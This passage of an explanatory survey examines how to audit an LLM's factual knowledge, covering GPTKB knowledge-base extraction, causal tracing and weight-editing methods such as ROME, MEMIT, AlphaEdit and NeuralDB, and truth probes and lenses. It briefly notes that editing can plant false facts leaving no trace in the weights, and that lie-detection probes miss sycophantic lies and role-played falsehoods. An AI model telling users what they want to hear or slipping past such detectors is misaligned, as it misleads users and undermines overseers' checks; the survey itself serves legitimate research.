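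Both lists identify entities by name, so they merge different things that share a name. To prevent this, *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) gives each entity an identifier, a short description and a set of aliases. The resulting list, GPTKB 2.0, appeared in August 2026 and has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. GPT-5.1 supplies the triples and descriptions, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini decides which names refer to the same thing.

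Suppose the list already contains Munich, the capital of Bavaria, and GPT-5.1 produces the triple (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich). GPT-5-mini classifies "Munich" as a named entity, using the whole triple as context. The program then retrieves the five entities with the most similar names, and GPT-5-mini chooses one of these, "none of above" or "unsure". A city is not an actor's notable work, so the right choice is "none of above".

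GPT-5.1 next writes a description of the new entity, a 2005 historical drama thriller. In a second round, GPT-5-mini compares this description with those of other entities named exactly "Munich", in case the film is already on the list but was not among the five candidates. If there is still no match, the film gets its own identifier. When the film reaches the front of the queue, the request for triples includes the description so that GPT-5.1 returns facts about the film and not the city.

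The second round matters most for very common names. The finished list has 309 separate entities called "Faculty of Law". Hu and colleagues checked 100 merged entries in a smaller list made without this round, and 22 had further duplicates elsewhere in that list.

The same procedure can merge different names. When "The Big Apple" appeared in a triple about the Emerald City, the program added it to the aliases of New York City. Of 100 merges between different names, 91 were correct, as were 98 of 100 merges between identical names. One of the mistakes merged Eleonora Gonzaga, the mother of a sixteenth-century duke of Urbino, with an empress of the same name who lived a century later. Merging two Jane Does in this way could give one of them the other's birthday.

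An inspector could trace such a mistake. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a website that records each decision, including the candidates, the triple used as context and the prompt. Users can check, for example, how the program distinguished London's Hyde Park from others of that name. But the record shows only how the list was made. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that individual triples have no references, so an inspector can tell that GPT-5.1 gave Jane Doe's date of birth, but not which document it learned the date from.

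### Checking the list against the web

For each version, a language model compared 1,000 sampled triples with search results. It could also rate a triple as plausible if the search results were consistent with it but didn't confirm it, and it gave this rating to 61 percent of the first list.

| Version | Model questioned | Triples | Cost | Judged true | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | $3,500 | 31% | 7% |
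| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | $14,136 | 75.5% | 19.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | $6,992 | 92.8% | 0.5% |

For GPTKB 2.0, one of the researchers also checked 200 triples by hand and rated 94.5 percent true and 2.0 percent false. If 2.0 percent of the whole list is false, that is about 770,000 triples, but this estimate is rough because it rests on only four triples rated false. A second researcher checked 100 of the same triples and rated 90 percent true.

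The newest list's lead is partly due to easier checking. Its judge could write its own search queries and read a description of each subject. Without the descriptions, the share of triples rated true fell from 92.8 to 80 percent. A different judge, with fixed search queries and no descriptions, rated 79.9 percent true and 19.9 percent false, which is close to the result for GPTKB v1.5. Descriptions make triples easier to understand, but GPT-5.1 wrote both, and Hu and colleagues concede that the descriptions could bias the judge.

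All of these figures measure agreement with the web. An audit also needs a list that matches what the model has learned, including its errors. If GPT-5.1 has learned a wrong date for Jane Doe, a faithful list has to include that date, even though leaving it out would improve the accuracy score.

### Whether a second run gives the same list

A list of a model's facts is a poor record if asking again produces a different list. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. About half of the answers contained around 21 triples each, and another third contained around 38. The shorter answers together contained 79 different triples, some of them paraphrases, so each shorter answer included only about a quarter of that total.

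Repeating a whole run is too expensive at full scale. Giordano and Razniewski (2025) therefore restricted the method to three narrow topics in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the companies in a German stock index. They ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each topic, with the same seed and prompt every time and the randomness setting at zero. All 30 runs ended on their own. A run on Babylon took about three hours and found around 1,670 entities.

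To compare two lists, they used the Jaccard similarity,

J = entries on both lists / entries on at least one list,

which averaged 0.33 for the Babylonian entities. Two lists of 1,670 entries with J = 1/3 share 835 entries, or half of each list. With near-identical names included, 58.3 percent of entities had a match. Many of the others were missing because the program never reached them: if one run doesn't mention a king, it doesn't ask about the king's relatives either.

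Changing the seed or raising the randomness made almost no further difference, but changing the language did. Even after translation into English, only 28.1 percent of entities had a match across ten languages. The runs in Italian, German and French were still going after 96 hours, in part because the model kept producing variants such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Three of the five other models tested also failed to finish. One of them kept adding "-mu" to a royal name, and each longer version counted as a new entity.

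Well-known entities came up more reliably. J was 0.51 for the most popular quarter of the entities found in Wikidata and 0.22 for entities not in Wikidata. The Celestial Bull, for instance, had seven triples in two of the ten runs and none in the other eight. Jane Doe is closer in fame to the Celestial Bull than to Hammurabi, so her absence from one list is weak evidence that the model has no date for her.

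Giordano and Razniewski recommend combining several runs. When they kept only the entities that appeared in all three runs, the share with a match in another three-run combination rose to 75 percent. Their published lists include triples that appeared in at least three of ten runs. Combining runs makes a list more stable, but it can also remove an error that the model makes only occasionally.

### What a query over the whole list can reveal

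A model can't count its own facts on request. Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many people it knew and received an evasive answer, whereas GPTKB v1.5 lists 1.2 million people. It also lists more than three times as many Canadian entities as Chinese ones, although ChatGPT answered that it probably knew more about Chinese entities. A single database query yields such a figure, and an inspector could use a similar query to find everyone with two birth dates or a death date before their birth date.

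The list also shows roughly when the model's training text ends. Deaths dated to 2024 become much rarer by June, and OpenAI gives 1 June 2024 as GPT-4.1's cutoff.

Some of these counts depend on which details the model includes in its output. ChatGPT answered that it knew more males than females, and Ghosh and colleagues mark this as false because the list has 1.16 females for every male. But only about 22 percent of the people on the list have a stated gender. The first GPTKB also listed more people as female (15,000) than male (8,000), although more of the first names were male. GPT-4o-mini apparently stated gender more often for women. If GPT-4.1 does the same, ChatGPT's answer may have been right. In GPTKB 2.0, the stated genders are about 70,000 male and 34,000 female.

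### Facts that are missing and facts that go unused

Any such list leaves out facts the model could have stated. The program uses one prompt and can miss entities that no earlier answer mentioned. It also usually stops early. Giordano and Razniewski estimate that a topic is complete about 20 layers after the program first reaches it. The first GPTKB and version 1.5 both stopped after ten layers, so by this cautious rule none of their topics can count as complete. For GPTKB 2.0, the program asked about roughly 1 million of the 1.6 million entities. The other 600,000 appear only in answers about other entities.

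Asking until nothing new comes up doesn't solve this. In the method from *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026), a program keeps questioning a model about a topic and stops when, for example, a round adds less than 1 percent to the facts collected so far. The paper calls the resulting boundary "pipeline-dependent" because a different way of asking could move it. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) use "stated knowledge" for what models mention in reply to open requests, and they built a test of it with 10,000 entities.

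Hu and colleagues accept that better prompts may exist and, like Petroni and colleagues, call their results a lower bound. The results are a reasonable lower bound on what a model can state, but duplicates and invented entries inflate the count. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that at least 2 percent of the entities in GPTKB v1.5 are duplicates.

A bigger problem for an audit is that a model may state a fact in one context and fail to use it in another. Marriage provides a simple test, because if A is B's spouse, B is also A's. In GPTKB v1.5, only 16 percent of spouse statements have a matching reverse statement. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 statements without a match and asked GPT-4.1 for the reverse. It named the right person in 9 percent of cases, gave no answer in 13 percent and made something up in the rest. GPTKB therefore lacked a few facts that the model could state, but in most cases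 GPT-4.1 could name one partner's spouse and not the other's.

The same could happen with Jane Doe. GPT-5.1 may give the correct date for the list when asked for triples, while an assistant built on it uses a different date when filling in a form. The list alone can't rule this out, so the inspector still needs an intervention.

Hu and colleagues don't claim that the list of facts in GPTKB is complete or true. They consider "belief base" as good a name for it as "knowledge base", since it contains false and contradictory statements. They treat the contradictions as findings about the model, and an inspector can likewise use them to find where its answers are unreliable. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski call GPTKB 2.0 a "materialized approximation" of the model's factual beliefs. Giordano and Razniewski's results support a similar but narrower claim, that repeated runs recover a stable core of well-known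 facts.

To reduce errors, Hu and colleagues suggest using more cautious prompts or leaving out triples in which the model has little confidence. They don't expect larger models to solve the problem on their own, because the errors would move to more obscure subjects. Veseli and colleagues had already tried a confidence filter with GPT-3 and estimated that it could add 27 million statements to Wikidata with 90 percent accuracy. Filtering is useful for building a database, but an inspector also needs the doubtful statements, because the assistant may repeat them to users.

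Correcting Jane Doe's date in GPTKB 2.0 would not change GPT-5.1's weights, so an assistant that answers from those weights could still give the old date.

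## The view that facts can be found and rewritten in the weights

If Jane Doe's wrong date comes from an assistant's weights, a developer could try to correct it with a locate-and-edit method, which changes only the weights thought to hold the date. This costs less than retraining the model, which would be far too expensive for one date. Locate-and-edit methods require full access to the model, so an outside inspector can use them only if the developer publishes the weights or cooperates.

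Supporters of this view claim that an auditor could find where a model stores a fact and change that fact alone. This claim depends on treating the model's feed-forward blocks as a memory.

### What the keys and values contain

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested whether the units in these blocks work as keys and values. They used a 16-layer model with 4,096 units in each layer and sampled ten units per layer. For each sampled unit, they collected the 25 sentence openings from the training text that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

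The students found at least one pattern for every unit and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers most patterns were superficial. One unit in the first layer, for example, responded to text ending in "substitutes". Patterns in the higher layers had more to do with meaning. A unit in layer 13 responded to text that breaks off in the middle of a time range, and one in layer 16 to text about television shows.

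Geva and colleagues converted each unit's value weights into a ranking of possible next words. They then compared the top word with the word that came next in the text that activated the unit most. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, which is low but far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance.

None of these patterns is a single fact like a birthday. A typical text activated between 10 and 50 percent of the units in a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single unit in it. So even if the blocks are memories, a fact usually comes from many units together. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of what the block does.

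### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a way to find out which activations matter for one particular fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed it on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". A trace has four steps:

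1. Run the model normally, save all its activations and note the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model loses much of its information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer replace the running vector with the one saved in step 1. Let the rest of the computation continue from there.
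4. Note how much of the lost probability returns, then repeat step 3 for every other token and layer.

The measure for each position is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P("Seattle" with noise and one vector restored) − P("Seattle" with noise).

Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly and averaged the results. The noise reduced the average probability of the right word from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 percentage points, almost half the loss.

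Vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a large effect, as expected, because the model computes its next word from them. The effect in the middle layers at the subject's last token was a discovery. In "Jane Doe's date of birth is", the subject's last token is "Doe", which the network processes without any information about the question that follows.

Meng and colleagues next separated the effects of the feed-forward blocks from those of the attention blocks. Restoring the output of a single block had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. They then restored a running vector while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers no longer had an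 effect, which means that their earlier effect had passed through the feed-forward blocks above them.

From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers receive a vector representing the subject and add the properties the model has learned about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact equally well.

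Some facts do not follow the average pattern. When the model named the developer of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi". An inspector would therefore have to trace Jane Doe's date individually rather than assume that it fits the pattern.

A trace also doesn't show which weights put the date in a vector. The noise removes information about Jane Doe in general, so a large effect shows only that the vector carries something about her that the model needs to produce the date.

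### How a model recalls a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked parts of the computation, rather than restoring activations, to see how information moves. They used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". Their account of recall has three steps.

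The first is enrichment of the subject. At the last token of "Beats Music", the early feed-forward blocks add many things that the model associates with the company. Geva and colleagues showed this by converting the running vector partway through the network into a ranking of words, as the model does after the last layer. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a subject, excluding common words, also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL reduced this share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention blocks reduced it by less than 30 percent.

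Next, the relation passes to the last token of the prompt. When Geva and colleagues stopped that token from attending to the words outside the subject's name, such as "is owned by", the probability of the answer fell by 35 to 45 percent. Blocking attention to the subject's name had its effect in later layers, where it reduced the probability by up to 60 percent. The relation therefore reaches the last token before the information about the subject does.

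Finally, attention extracts the attribute that fits the relation. In 68.2 percent of the prompts for GPT-2 XL, the top-ranked word in at least one attention block's update to the last token was the model's final answer. The same was true of feed-forward blocks in 31.3 percent of the prompts. Attention did more than copy the answer, because the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector before the extraction.

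For Jane Doe, the early blocks would add her job, her nationality and the wrong date of birth to the vector at "Doe". Information from the words "date of birth" would reach the end of the prompt, and attention would then pick out the date from the vector at "Doe".

This account locates facts in more places than the first one. The early feed-forward blocks play a larger part, and the attention blocks also hold some facts. In 30.2 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found an attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention block) whose weights linked the subject directly to the answer. They acknowledge that converting vectors into words is only approximate, especially in early layers.

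The relation may also contribute knowledge. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, repeated causal tracing with noise on the words of the relation instead of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, restoring activations at the relation's last token recovered 2.23 points on average across the layers, against at most 0.06 at any other token. The vector at that token gradually accumulated words that suit the relation, mostly through the feed-forward blocks, until about layer 36. On this evidence, a model completing "was born in" draws suitable places from the relation as well as using facts about the person.

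### Rewriting one fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues used their traces to choose where to edit. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one weight matrix in one middle layer.

ROME uses "key" differently from the work on individual units. Its key, k, is the whole list of numbers n₁, n₂, n₃, … that the units in a block produce at one token. The columns of the matrix W are the units' value weights, so the block's output is Wk = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + n₃v₃ + …. From here on, v without a subscript is the output that the block should have after the edit.

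An engineer obtains k and v before changing any weights. To obtain k for Jane Doe, the engineer runs the model on about 50 short random texts that each end with her name, and averages the lists at the last token. To obtain v, the engineer replaces the block's output with a trial vector and adjusts that vector in small steps until the model completes "Jane Doe's date of birth is" with the right date. The adjustment also keeps the model's predictions after "Jane Doe is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes her as the same kind of thing.

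The new matrix, W′, has to satisfy W′k = v while disturbing the old memories as little as possible. Let K be a matrix with the old keys as its columns, and let V hold the outputs that belong to them. Meng and colleagues assume that training made W the best fit to these pairs, so that the sum of squared errors in WK − V is as small as it can be. A standard result for such fits is

WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

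and ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. W′ should also fit the old pairs as well as possible, but under the condition that W′k = v. The usual method for minimising under a condition, Lagrange multipliers, gives

W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ,

where Λ is a column of numbers still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V:

(W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and therefore W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, the matrix that undoes multiplication by C. Putting this W′ into the condition W′k = v gives Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk), and the complete update is

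W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The column v − Wk is the output the engineer wants minus the current output. The row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines how much of that correction each key receives. The denominator is a single number that ensures k receives the full correction. The change to W is one column times one row, which is called a rank-one matrix.

C summarises how strongly the old keys use each direction. Nobody has a list of all the keys from training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C by running the model on Wikipedia text.

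Two numbers per key are enough to try the formula. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and let k = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0, 1). Then:

- the present output is Wk = (0.6, 0.8), so the gap is v − Wk = (−0.6, 0.2);
- the denominator is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1;
- the column (−0.6, 0.2) times the row (0.6, 0.8) is [[−0.36, −0.48], [0.12, 0.16]];
- adding this to the identity gives W′ = [[0.64, −0.48], [0.12, 1.16]].

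The new matrix maps k to (0, 1), as intended. The output for the key (0.8, −0.6) stays at (0.8, −0.6) because that key is orthogonal to k. But the key (1, 0) has an overlap of 0.6 with k, so it receives 0.6 of the correction, and its output moves from (1, 0) to (0.64, 0.12). If (1, 0) were the key for Jane's sister Joan, correcting Jane's date could change what the model outputs about Joan, much as correcting Anna's month could change Ben's.

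C reduces this damage for keys that occur often. Suppose the old keys were nine copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), so that C = [[9, 0], [0, 1]]. The formula still maps k to (0, 1), and the output for (1, 0) moves only to about (0.94, 0.02). However, the output for the rarer key (0.8, −0.6) now changes too, to about (1.18, −0.73).

The formula also gives a reason to doubt that an edit changes only one fact. The key k represents Jane Doe, while the relation appears only in v, so a question about her job produces nearly the same key and also receives the new output. Liu and colleagues observed that after ROME changed the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British, models also gave answers related to Britain when asked about his wife.

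Liu and colleagues' method, RETS, edits a later layer at the last token of the relation, after information about both the person and the question has reached that token. An added constraint confines the edit to the chosen person. They report that RETS beat the leading locate-and-edit methods by over 30 percent at leaving a person's other facts unchanged.

### The original tests of ROME

Earlier test sets often contained new answers that the model was already likely to give, which made editing look easy. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each contain a false statement to edit into the model, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". A model is unlikely to have learned these statements in training, so it should produce them only if the edit has worked.

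Each record also includes two rephrasings of the statement, ten prompts about similar subjects (neighbours) and three openings for longer texts. The edit succeeds on the statement or a rephrasing if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one. For neighbours, the true answer must remain more probable. If an edit makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in another city, for example, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris.

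The table gives the percentage of successes on 7,500 records, with one edit made to GPT-2 XL at a time. MEND trains a second network to predict suitable weight changes.

| Method | Edited statement | Rephrasings | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
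| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. After the edit about Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had collaborated with "a fellow physician" and invented the first vaccine, although the edit mentioned neither. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer, the same error it had made before the edit.

Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models with 50 different edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to choose ROME's text over text from limited further training as more consistent with the new fact, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

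Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at other layers and tokens. It worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where they had measured the largest effects in tracing, and they took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. That inference is disputed, because later work found that edits can also succeed in layers other than those where tracing locates the fact.

These tests date from 2022 and used models far smaller than today's. Each also involved only one fact in one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

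### Thousands of edits at once

A model with one wrong birthday probably has many. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to thousands of facts. Their method, MEMIT, collects all the new keys in a matrix K₁ and all the gaps between desired and present outputs in a matrix R. The update for one layer is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with W′ = W + Δ.

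C₀ plays the same role as C in ROME, but is multiplied by a weight that sets how much the old memories count relative to the new ones. ROME makes the edited key produce exactly the desired output, whereas MEMIT computes the best compromise between old and new pairs. In the two-number example, if C₀ is the identity, MEMIT maps k to (0.3, 0.9), halfway between the old output and the desired one.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8, which were chosen using tracing. MEMIT first computes the running vector that the model should have after layer 8 for each edited fact. It then changes layer 3 to close one sixth of the gap between the current vector and this target, runs the model again, changes layer 4 to close one fifth of the remaining gap, and continues until layer 8 closes the rest. If every layer met its target exactly, each would contribute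 one sixth of the change. MEMIT has to run the model again after changing each layer because each change alters the keys in the layers above.

With 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT succeeded on 98.9 percent of the edited statements, 88.6 percent of the rephrasings and 73.7 percent of the neighbours. The unedited model scored 83.5 percent on the neighbours. ROME, applied 10,000 times, scored about 50 percent on all three measures. MEMIT took 7.4 hours, though Meng and colleagues expected parallel computation to shorten this. For fewer than about ten edits, ROME did better on rephrasings.

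Some relations, such as the sport an athlete plays, were harder to edit than others. MEMIT is also limited to facts of the form subject, relation and object. It doesn't cover knowledge such as mathematics or reasoning about time, so an engineer could use it to insert Jane Doe's date of birth but not to repair how the model calculates her age.

### Keeping edits away from other knowledge

In MEMIT, fitting the new facts better can mean fitting the old ones worse. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to remove this conflict in *AlphaEdit* by allowing only changes that have almost no effect on a chosen sample of old keys.

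They obtain the sample, K₀, from 100,000 fact triples based on Wikipedia. The matrix K₀K₀ᵀ has a set of special directions, its eigenvectors, and each has a number, its eigenvalue, that measures how much the sampled keys use that direction. Fang and colleagues discard every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and build a projection matrix P from the others. Multiplying a change Δ by P removes the part that would act on the sampled keys, so that ΔPK₀ is zero or nearly zero and

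(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀.

In the small example, suppose the sample contains only the key (1, 0). P is then [[0, 0], [0, 1]], which allows changes only to the second column of W. If we ignore a term that keeps the change small, the new matrix is [[1, −0.75], [0, 1.25]]. It maps k to (0, 1) and leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged. But the output for (0.8, −0.6), which is not in the sample, changes to (1.25, −0.75). Joan's date is protected only if her key is in the sample or is a linear combination of keys in the sample.

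AlphaEdit is meant for successive batches of edits, so its formula also penalizes changes to earlier edits. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Meta's Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9 percent of the edited statements and 94.2 percent of the rephrasings, while MEMIT succeeded on about 65 percent of both. However, AlphaEdit's score on neighbours was 67.9 percent, down from 89.5 percent for the unedited model. The mathematical guarantee covers the sampled keys, and many of the neighbours evidently fell outside it.

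Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced the original success rates with the published code, and AlphaEdit also worked well on the newer Qwen2.5-3B. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, however, the new answer became more probable than the old one in only 45 percent of cases. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this is because Gemma 2 rescales the output of the feed-forward block, whereas AlphaEdit's formula assumes that the model adds this output to the running vector unchanged. An inspector would therefore have to test the method on each new type of model. In longer runs, AlphaEdit's performance had also deteriorated by 5,000 edits, so corrections might not last.

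### Edits as a table

Fei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralDB*, noticed that such edits already behave much like lookups. The updates of both MEMIT and AlphaEdit have the form Δ = RK₁ᵀS, where S is a matrix that depends on the method. After the edit, the output for any key k is therefore

(W + Δ)k = Wk + ω₁r₁ + ω₂r₂ + ω₃r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂, … are the stored corrections, one for each edited fact, and the weights ω₁, ω₂, … depend on how k compares with the edited keys. Fei and colleagues measured these weights in models with 1,000 edits. For a question about an edited fact, the weight of the matching correction was high, and in AlphaEdit it was close to 1. The other weights were close to 0.

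NeuralDB replaces the change to the weights with an explicit table of edited keys and their corrections. When the model runs, a small added module compares the current key with every key in the table. If the cosine similarity with the closest key exceeds a threshold, the module adds that key's correction to the block's output. Otherwise it adds nothing. In the small example, the key (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.6 with k. With any threshold above 0.6, k maps to (0, 1), and the outputs for the other two keys do not change.

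After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, NeuralDB succeeded on 99.2 percent of the edited statements, 85.9 percent of the rephrasings and 85.6 percent of the neighbours. Fei and colleagues also edited 100,000 facts from another test set. The edited model gave the new answer for 95.5 percent of them, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not fall.

After only 2,000 edits, NeuralDB scored 86.6 percent on rephrasings, while AlphaEdit scored 94.0 percent. This is probably because some rephrasings produce keys that fall below NeuralDB's threshold, so the model gives its old answer.

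The table also takes up space, adding about 150 million numbers for 10,000 facts, or roughly 2 percent of the model's size. At that rate, 100,000 facts would add about 1.5 billion numbers.

NeuralDB brings this approach close to an external store. An engineer can add, change or delete one entry without recalculating the others, which is difficult when thousands of edits share a weight matrix. But the entries are vectors, so an inspector can read the table only if someone has labelled each entry with the fact it changes. The table also covers only the edited facts. Jane Doe's wrong date would remain in the original weights, and the model would give it again if anyone deleted the entry that corrects it.

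### What editing could contribute to an audit

Meng and colleagues hope that a better understanding of networks will lead to more transparent ways to "edit, control, and audit models". Of the five things an inspector needs, locate-and-edit methods mainly offer a way to correct an item. They don't list a model's facts, because the user has to name the fact to trace or change. They also don't show which document a date came from or whether the date is correct. But an inspector could combine them with materialization, by finding a wrong date through questions and then correcting it in the weights.

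A precise edit could also help prove that an assistant relies on a stored fact. The inspector could edit Jane Doe's date of birth in a copy of the model and have both versions fill in the same form. If the two versions gave different ages, the assistant would appear to rely on the stored date. If they gave the same age, it might have come from a web page or another part of the network.

This test depends on how precise the edit is. If the edit also changes what the model outputs about Jane's nationality or her sister, those changes could be why the answer on the form differs. Marco Reus's wife and the lower scores on neighbours show that this can happen. The inspector would therefore have to check a range of related answers before drawing a conclusion.

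The same methods can also put false facts into a model, as Meng and colleagues warn. Ordinary weights contain no edit history, so an inspector who receives an edited model can't tell from the weights alone who changed Jane Doe's date, or when. The developer would have to keep a separate record of each edit and a copy of the original weights for comparison.

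## The view that a model's internal activity can be translated into words

Locate-and-edit methods work on a model's weights. A fourth group of researchers studies a model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing a particular answer. If they could translate these numbers into words, an inspector could read what the model represents about Jane Doe as it writes her date of birth, including things that never appear in the reply. To do this, outsiders would need published weights or the developer's cooperation, as they do for editing.

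### Probes for truth

A linear probe answers one yes-or-no question about an activation vector. To build one for truth, a researcher collects statements known to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". The researcher runs the model on each statement and saves the running vector h at the last token in one layer. The next step is to fit a direction w and a number b so that

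score = w · h + b

is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones.

A simple choice for w is the average vector of the true statements minus the average vector of the false ones. If these averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then w = (2, 0), and b = −4 puts the boundary halfway between them. A new statement with the vector (2.5, 4) scores 5 − 4 = 1, so the probe classifies it as true.

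Researchers test a probe on new statements and often report the AUC, which is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A high AUC means the layer contains information that separates these true statements from these false ones, but the model may not use that information when it answers. For example, Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found 15 features inside the small model GPT-2 that each responded strongly to one person's name. With all 15 switched off, the model still chose the right name in 98 percent of prompts.

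The direction may also track something that accompanies truth in the training data, such as wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked a 2023 result by Marks and Tegmark against classifiers that received only the words of each statement. After training on comparisons of numbers, the word classifier scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, where chance is 0.5, while the probes for two models scored 0.97, so wording can't explain the probes' result. But when the training data contained only "larger than" statements and the test only "smaller than" statements, the probes scored 0.07 for the smaller model and 0.55 for the larger one.

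Negation causes similar trouble. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple positive statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10 and worked well only in the middle layers. The direction found in early layers may track whether two things belong together, as Paris and France do even in "Paris is not in France".

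A probe can fail when questions are reworded. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an honesty direction with an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them.

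Sometimes a probe fails even though the model's internal activity contains the information. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a truth probe that did little better than chance when a model played a character who states falsehoods. Reading the vector at the end of the model's turn, instead of at the end of the statement, raised the probe's scores from about 0.6 to 0.9. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe trained only on cases where the model followed instructions can't distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions prescribed, even when another direction would recover the truth.

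Slocum and colleagues use truth probes as one measure of belief depth. An inspector could use a probe to score "Jane Doe was born on 3 May 1980" and the same sentence with other dates. A high score for 3 May, the wrong date, would suggest that the model represents it as true. But the inspector has to supply the dates to compare.

### Lenses

A lens produces a ranked list of words without the user having to supply candidates. The simplest is the logit lens, which multiplies a middle layer's vector by U, the fixed matrix the network normally uses after its last layer to score every token. Geva and colleagues used it to get "Marvel" and "Avenger" from the vector for "Iron Man". The logit lens assumes that every layer encodes words in the same way, so its results from early layers are often meaningless.

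Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change to the vector h in a middle layer changes the final vector, both at the same token and at later ones. The table of these effects is a matrix called the Jacobian. They average it over a thousand prompts to obtain one matrix J per layer:

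J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jh)),

where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The averaging removes effects that are specific to one prompt and leaves the words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

Suppose U takes the score for "March" from the first number of a vector and the score for "May" from the second, and the later layers swap the two numbers. For the middle-layer vector (1, 0), the logit lens gives "March". The Jacobian lens first applies the swap, which turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and so gives "May", the word the model would write.

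The lens can reveal a fact that the model uses without stating it. In *Jacobian Lens*, a demonstration on the model-inspection website Neuronpedia, a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answers correctly without writing "spider", and the lens is meant to reveal that intermediate step. Similarly, an inspector might find Jane Doe's birth month in the activations of an assistant that writes only her age.

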